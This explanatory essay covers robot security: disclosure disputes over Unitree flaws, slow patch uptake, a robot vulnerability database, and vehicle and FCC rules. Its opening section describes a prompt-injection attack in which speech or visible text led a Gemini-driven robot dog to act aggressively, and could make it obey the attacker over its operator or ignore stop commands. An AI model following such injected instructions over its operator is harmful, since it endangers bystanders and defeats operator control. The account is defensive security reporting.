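At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 presented an attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, the team influenced the robot only through its camera and microphone, without a password or any change to its software. Words spoken nearby could make its behaviour more aggressive. In another test, its behaviour changed markedly after its camera picked up an instruction to run at a person and jump.

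BT6's attack was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak like RoboPAIR, so the attacker could be anyone the robot can see or hear. BT6 warns that, besides triggering an unwanted movement, such an attack can replace the operator as the source of the robot's orders, or lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands. An emergency stop that depends on the model interpreting a command could therefore fail when the operator needs it. A separate stop that directly cuts power or halts movement would be safer.

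VicOne had staged a similar demonstration at the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan earlier in the year. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog that switched from a friendly gesture to a fighting stance after seeing a printed leaflet. VicOne had trained the robot to perform both, so the test showed that text could make it choose the wrong one, not that a robot on sale would hit someone.

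These accounts don't give a success rate for either demonstration across many attempts in ordinary surroundings. The demonstrations are good evidence that the failure is possible, but not of how often it would happen on a busy street.

### Ordinary software flaws in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes some of the most widely studied robots, and its dealings with researchers changed considerably in about a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of several models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that they warned one compromised robot could take over others nearby.

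The researchers had been trying to report the problem since the spring. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, they tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, and Unitree set up an address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion. The flaws were still unpatched when the researchers published. Nine days later, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update (Pandaily, *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, 2025).

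Makris reported another flaw through AHA!, a hackers' group that can issue official vulnerability numbers. The group published it on 26 February 2026, eight weeks after Makris first contacted them. The flaw could let an attacker replace a robot's whole operating system, either disabling the robot permanently or leaving a hidden way back in. It appeared to affect every robot Unitree then sold. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications".

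AHA! released a working tool the same day. Doing so without even a short private warning was hard to justify, because the group had eight weeks to send one. In its favor, AHA! knew of no public way to install altered software without the owner noticing, and the tool also lets owners inspect machines they have paid for. But the group acknowledged that the flaw would be much more useful to an attacker who found such a way, and a maker can prepare for that only if it knows about the flaw. On the same day, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) recorded a separate flaw in the Go2, found by Laflamme and Ruikai Peng.

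Laflamme's next report went much better. He found flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot sold for research and education, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control without a password. Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service in July, within about two months of the report, and paid him $5,000 on 6 August. He published his findings on 27 August and, according to Paganini, called the collaboration close to ideal.

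| Published | Notice to Unitree | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several months | Unitree announced on 29 September that it had fixed most problems |
| February 2026, through AHA! | None | AHA! listed no fix |
| August 2026 | About two months before the cloud fix | Cloud service corrected in July, with new robot software on 1 September |

The August change to the cloud service stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it but did not remove the flaws inside the robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that nobody had confirmed which software version, if any, fixed them. Unitree released a new version four days later. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

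Complete control of a robot is more dangerous than one misunderstood instruction. Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the G1's cameras and microphones or disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). However, an ordinary flaw like this can be fixed completely, while a weakness in how a model interprets speech and images may not be.

### Why repairs take longer

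A flaw in a cloud service is the easiest kind to repair, even when the affected machines are in people's homes. A researcher found that he could make one Shark robot vacuum send commands to others, and used this to reach the camera and stored floor plan of a second vacuum he owned. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark's maker repaired its cloud service by 20 July 2026 and that owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

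A flaw inside a robot, vehicle or drone lasts until someone installs an update. If a tenth of the owners who have not yet updated do so each week, about 66 per cent of the machines would still be vulnerable after four weeks and 28 per cent after twelve. A 30-day embargo that began on the day the update was released would therefore end with most machines unprotected. A finder could reasonably disclose that the flaw exists when the update is released, so that owners know to install it, and withhold the attack technique until most of them have done so.

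Slow updating is more dangerous when an attack can spread between machines. If each compromised robot would otherwise infect five others, the attack keeps growing until more than 80 per cent of robots have the update (1 − 1/5). At the rate in this example, that would take 16 weeks. Laflamme tested spread between only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how many others each robot would infect in a warehouse or on a campus. That would depend on how many robots come within range of one another and how quickly someone notices the attack.

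Machine owners also have good reasons to delay updates. A factory may need to stop production and test the new software, since a faulty update could cause an accident. Cars and industrial machines can stay in use for well over a decade, longer than some makers support them or stay in business. An unsupported robot is like a downloaded open-weight model, because knowledge of its flaws spreads but it receives no fixes.

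Some makers have released no fix for reported flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, on three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged Ghost Robotics robot that armed forces use. Someone on the robot's own wireless network could watch its cameras and steer it. An attacker could also stop the real operator from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published the advisory. Publishing it gave owners a reason to keep strangers off that network, but also revealed the flaws to attackers.

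A pedestrian cannot update a passing car or learn that its owner ignored a warning, and most of the people at risk from a delivery robot can do nothing either. The benefit of publishing an attack therefore depends on whether owners and regulators act on the information.

### How far distance and local conditions protect people

Many attacks are less threatening than they look in a demonstration. An altered sign has to work on a moving machine, from the right angle and distance and in changing light. Someone attacking over Bluetooth has to be nearby and may be seen. A successful attack may affect only one machine, whereas a chatbot jailbreak can be reused anywhere. These limits are a good reason to discount some laboratory results, especially those from simulation alone.

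They protect much less against attacks through a network. The Shark researcher watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours and saw about 674,000 vacuums give a reply associated with the command feature. This illustrates how one cloud flaw can put distant machines at risk, although it does not mean that he controlled the vacuums or that all of them were vulnerable. An attack that passes from robot to robot also reduces the protection that short radio range provides.

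On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of security flaws with help from VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79 per cent) over a network or from nearby, and that only eight required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some existing access to the machine's software.

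Those totals cover AI software and drones as well as robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (65 per cent) over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot flaws, just under half, compared with 90 per cent of the flaws in AI software. Some flaws with no recorded fix may have been fixed, but an owner who cannot find out is not much better off than one whose robot is still vulnerable.

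The database is less independent than its name suggests. The Robotic Hacking Community says its conference village is the work of the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7, although VicOne's *As Robots Move into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". VicOne sells security for vehicles and robots, so it has a commercial interest in how dangerous robots appear to be. It also receives reports of flaws in both under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

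Others can check the counts despite that interest, because the flaws are public. The group's judgement that 81 robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety needs more caution, as the group stresses that this is its own analysis and not a record of attacks. An earlier collection also came from a specialist firm, Alias Robotics. Its *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* listed more than 280 flaws and argued that disclosure deadlines would make robots safer by pushing makers to fix flaws sooner. Companies that sell security seem to be keeping records that nobody else keeps.

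### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. It took effect in 2021, and since July 2024 it has covered all new vehicles of the relevant types in the EU. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing security risks during design, production and use on the road. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks and flaws, respond to them within a reasonable time, and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

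This suits long-lived machines better than a single inspection before sale, because the duty continues afterwards. However, the annual report goes to an authority, and the regulation does not settle what the public learns or guarantee that an independent finder will get an answer or permission to publish. It also does not cover household robots or drones, and the United States does not apply it.

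### What the American ban covers

The United States has relied more on keeping products out of its market. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be imported or sold, added "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC's notice (2026) covers all foreign-produced devices of this kind unless the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, exempts them, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the measure as widely understood to target China.

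The definition of advanced robotic devices covers mobile robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as navigation. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the definition includes many robot vacuums and lawnmowers. It excludes connected vehicles, fixed industrial robots and regulated medical devices. It also excludes drones, because the FCC had listed foreign-produced ones separately in December 2025.

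The ban applies to new models. The FCC's fact sheet (2026) confirms that people may keep using robots they own and that shops may still import and sell previously approved models. New customers can therefore still buy a vulnerable model if it was already approved. The ban may reduce the number of foreign robots in the country over time, but it does not repair any of them or require their makers to accept reports of flaws.

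Under the FCC's rules, putting a device on the list also blocks changes to models approved earlier, including security updates, so the listing could have made existing robots less safe. The agency avoided this by issuing a waiver on the same day. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that protect consumers to continue until at least 1 January 2029. A similar FCC waiver (2026), with the same minimum term, covers foreign drones approved before their own ban.

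The waivers permit updates but do not require anyone to supply them. A maker that can no longer launch products in the United States has less commercial reason to support American customers, though it may still write patches for customers elsewhere. Hardware changes to a robot still require a separate waiver, which matters if software alone cannot correct a flaw. The law firm Pillsbury mentions a proposal to stop further imports and marketing of previously approved "military-grade" drones. That would go further than the robot ban, but neither measure would fix machines already in use.

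Still, a government may reasonably support the ban because a maker could deliberately misuse its access to thousands of machines, a risk that no disclosure programme can remove. According to K&L Gates, the official justification cited a report of a possible built-in backdoor in foreign robot dogs, as well as flaws that outsiders could exploit. Limiting new sales would reduce dependence on makers the government does not trust. But country of manufacture is a poor guide to ordinary security flaws, as shown by the Vision 60, whose maker, Ghost Robotics, is based in Philadelphia.

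The ban may also affect how makers treat researchers. The incidents cited to justify it include the Unitree exploit that Makris and Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. A foreign maker could conclude that it may lose access to the American market if its flaws are reported publicly. K&L Gates interprets the exemption process more as favouring companies that promise to move production to the United States than as testing technical security. If so, repairing flaws quickly does little to help a maker win an exemption.

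The Department of War could correct this by asking everyone who applies for an exemption to maintain a reporting channel and commit to a minimum period of security updates. For robots already sold, the FCC more urgently needs to make its permission for security updates permanent. Many of those robots could still be in use in 2029, and their flaws will be better known by then.
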